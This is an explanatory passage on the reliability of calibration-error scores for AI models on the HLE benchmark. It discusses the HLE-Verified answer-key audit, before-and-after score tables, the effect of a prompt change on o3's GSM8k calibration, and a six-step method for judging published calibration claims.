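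In the *Nature* paper, the organizers reply that their review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%, which rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. They argue that a single reviewer can miss a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, and that some answers come from contributors' unpublished experiments. Some multiple-choice questions also ask only for the most plausible option. These are reasonable objections to calling every flagged answer wrong, but an answer that only its author can confirm is weak evidence that a model is overconfident.

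The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Domain experts checked all 2,500 questions, and AI models solved each one eight times to provide supporting evidence. The experts passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

These numbers don't mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. Many revisions changed only the explanation accompanying the answer, which isn't used in grading. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, which left many questions in other fields uncertain.

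Most of the answers that needed correcting were wrong, rather than incomplete or badly formatted. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The answer in the key was less than 1, on the grounds that rounding differs between computations, but the correct theoretical answer is exactly 1.

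### Scores before and after correction

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions in both versions, running each question five times. The table gives accuracy and RMS calibration error before and after the revision. The last column covers only questions whose wording or reference answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Calibration error, changed questions |
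|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56% → 49% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45% → 36% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55% → 46% | 70% → 39% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73% → 63% | 83% → 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40% → 32% | 59% → 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56% → 46% | 70% → 28% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66% → 57% | 79% → 44% |

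Each model's calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, about as much as its accuracy rose, as expected when an overconfident model's right answers stop counting as wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. The sum of the two, which approximates an overconfident model's average confidence, changed little, from 77 to 80, so the improvement came almost entirely from the labels and not from lower confidence.

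For most models, the accuracy gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. This implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a new wording or answer.

Some entries in the table are doubtful. Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 have identical accuracies before the revision, on both the full set and the changed questions, but the paper's text implies a slightly different starting accuracy for Qwen. One set of figures was probably copied into the wrong row. The paper also calls the code's setting of 100 a smoothing parameter, but in the version of the code described above it is the number of answers per bin.

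A more serious concern is that AI models helped with the corrections. They flagged questions on which their answers disagreed with the key, and proposed repairs for the experts to consider. This makes it easier to catch errors that mark models' correct answers wrong than errors that mark their wrong answers correct. Any mistakes the repairing and tested models share would also make the tested models look better. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

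After the repairs, models did better on the changed questions than on the rest. Grok 4.1 got 43% of the changed questions right, but only about 24% of the others. This is almost certainly partly because questions with wrong answer keys could pass the original filter without being hard, so they should be easier once corrected. Some of the repairs may also have followed the models' answers too closely, and the published scores can't rule that out.

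### Can confidence reveal faulty questions?

Zhai and colleagues report a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or answer key. Their experiment supports this only for errors in the question. When they repaired faulty wording, mean confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. The models' confidence apparently reflected, to some extent, whether a question was ambiguous or lacked information.

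A wrong reference answer can't lower a model's confidence the way a badly worded question can, because the model never sees the reference answer. If the model solves the question, it will state high confidence, and the judge will record a confident error. Low confidence may therefore help auditors find badly worded questions. To find wrong reference answers, they should check the confident answers that the judge rejected, especially when several models gave the same one.

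HLE's label errors probably depend on confidence, because faulty question wording lowers confidence and wrong answer keys distort the results most among confident answers. A correction that assumes the same error rates at every confidence level would therefore be unreliable.

### What wrong keys can and can't explain

The limit derived earlier for RMS calibration error is the share of wrong labels if those labels are spread evenly over the bins, and the square root of that share in the worst case.

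To be generous to the models, suppose that 26% of HLE's labels are wrong, the share of text questions that Zhai and colleagues changed. The real share is lower, because a wrong key produces a wrong label only when the model's answer is right or happens to match the key. The limits are then:

| Published error | Lowest true error, wrong labels spread evenly | Lowest true error, worst case |
|---|---|---|
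| 89% (GPT-4o) | 63% | 38% |
| 70% | 44% | 19% |
| 39% (first place) | 13% | 0% |
| 20% (second place) | 0% | 0% |

Errors in the answer key therefore can't explain a calibration error of 70%, let alone 89%. Models were badly overconfident on HLE, as originally reported, although the exact figures are unreliable.

If correcting the answer key had the same effect as it did for the seven models in *HLE-Verified*, a calibration error of 20% would fall to between 10% and 13% for a model that was overconfident throughout. If the model was underconfident, the correction would increase its error. The leaderboard doesn't give mean confidence, so readers can't tell which case applies.

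RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and measured accuracy in each bin, so label errors distort it more when they are concentrated in a few bins. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 8% of a perfectly calibrated model's answers. If these rejections are spread evenly over the bins, the RMS calibration error is 8%. If they all fall among the most confident quarter of the answers, it is 16%. Errors in the answer key could easily be concentrated this way, because models are most confident on questions they can solve.

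These limits apply only when the labels change and the answers stay the same. Zhai and colleagues also rewrote questions and ran the models again, so their before-and-after scores reflect new answers and confidences as well as better labels. The rise in accuracy matches the fall in error, which suggests that the labels mattered most, but the table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Changes to the benchmark cause a similar problem. HLE had 2,700 public questions after its second review, and the organizers settled on 2,500 in April 2025, after removing errors and questions that a web search could answer. They also keep updating a version called HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they replaced some of its questions that had become easy with harder ones. If a model had answered 10% of the exam correctly and those questions were replaced with ones it got wrong with the same confidence,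 its average overconfidence would rise by 10 percentage points without any change in the model. Calibration errors on different versions therefore shouldn't be compared.

### A new prompt, a different score

Han and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models on GSM8k, a set of simple math problems that the models solve almost perfectly, and used the same judge to grade the answers. o3 was right 96.7% of the time with a mean confidence of 84%, so it was underconfident by 13 points, whereas it had been overconfident by 35 points on HLE. Its RMS calibration error on GSM8k was 24%.

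They then changed one line of the prompt to ask o3 to explain its confidence as well as its answer. o3 never gave the explanation, but it stopped giving confidences below 50%. Its mean confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

The size of this fall depends partly on the formula used. If o3 was underconfident at every level, its ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence, which fell from about 13% to 7%. The RMS error fell much further because the new prompt removed the very low confidences, whose large gaps from accuracy count most when squared. A paper could therefore correctly report that the prompt cut miscalibration by more than 60%, using RMS error, or by almost half, using ECE.

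At this level of accuracy, label errors also matter more. o1 gave a confidence of 100% to nearly every answer, so its calibration error of 4% is the share of answers that the judge marked wrong. Han and colleagues attribute part of that share to mistakes in the labels or by the judge. If those mistakes account for all of it, o1 was perfectly calibrated on these problems.

One published figure must be wrong. With the new prompt, o1 has a listed accuracy of 93.3%, a mean confidence of 100% and a calibration error of 4%, but the gap between that confidence and accuracy would make the error more than 6%. According to the text, no model's accuracy changed, so 93.3% is probably a misprint for 96.3%.

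### Calibration claims by laboratories

Few developers publish enough for this kind of check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's leaderboard entry has none either.

*HLE-Verified* is a partial exception. It comes from Alibaba and its Qwen team, and it reports calibration errors for the company's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking of 66% on the original text questions and 57% on the revised ones. Both are the second highest in the table, so the company didn't choose a measure that flatters its model. The paper specifies the questions, the prompt, the number of runs and the code for the metric.

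The paper doesn't explain how the five runs entered the calculation. Pooling them would give more than 10,000 answers and over 100 bins, so leaving out the top bin would hardly matter. But all five answers to a question share the same reference answer, so pooling them doesn't average out errors in the reference answers.

### Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination

The HLE leaderboard describes calibration errors above 80% with accuracy below 10% as strong evidence of "confabulation/hallucination". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) object in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that calibration error isn't a proper measure of hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements. A model that gives every answer with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, though it hallucinates every time, and an error of 100% if they are all correct, though it never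 hallucinates.

HLE prompts every model for an answer, and its accuracy score gives no credit for declining. If GPT-4o had attached a confidence of 3% to every answer, its calibration error would have been close to zero, but it would still have answered 97% of the questions incorrectly. The low confidence would help only readers who saw it and took it seriously.

When a model has high calibration error, readers can't rely on its stated confidence to warn them about its mistakes. To learn how often a model makes things up, an evaluator needs to count wrong answers separately from refusals.

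### Reading a claim step by step

The following six steps apply to any published calibration score. The example is the 20% calibration error of the second-place model on the HLE leaderboard.

1. **Identify the confidence.** Here it is verbalized, in reply to one fixed prompt, and the judge records a missing value as 100%. The score says nothing about token confidence, and o3's results on GSM8k show that another prompt might change it a great deal.
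2. **Find out what counted as correct.** An AI judge, o3-mini, compared each answer with the reference and had instructions to reject any ambiguous match. If it wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers, that would lower an accuracy of 46.5% by about 2 points. Errors in the key probably matter more.
3. **Check the number of answers and the bins.** There were about 2,390 answers, not 2,500, in bins of 100. Chance would give a perfectly calibrated model a score of about 4% to 5%, so it can't explain 20%. The missing questions and the omitted top bin could both hide some miscalibration.
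4. **Compare mean confidence with accuracy.** The leaderboard gives only accuracy. Mean confidence can't be much above 67%, but it could be below 46.5%, in which case the model is underconfident.
5. **Estimate the effect of wrong labels.** Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points for other models when Zhai and colleagues corrected the questions and key. If this model is overconfident, its true error may be nearer 10% than 20%. If it is underconfident, its true error may be nearer 30%.
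6. **Look for a measure of ranking and a simple baseline.** The leaderboard gives neither AUROC nor a Brier score. A constant confidence of 46.5% would also score about 5%, so the 20% is no evidence that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The claim that this model is "20% miscalibrated" is therefore weak, but the claim that it is better calibrated than the third-place model is much stronger. The two models have almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. Wrong labels spread evenly over the bins could explain the whole difference only if at least 15% of each model's labels were wrong and they raised one model's measured calibration error while lowering the other's. That is unlikely when both models answered mostly the same questions and the same judge graded them with the same key.
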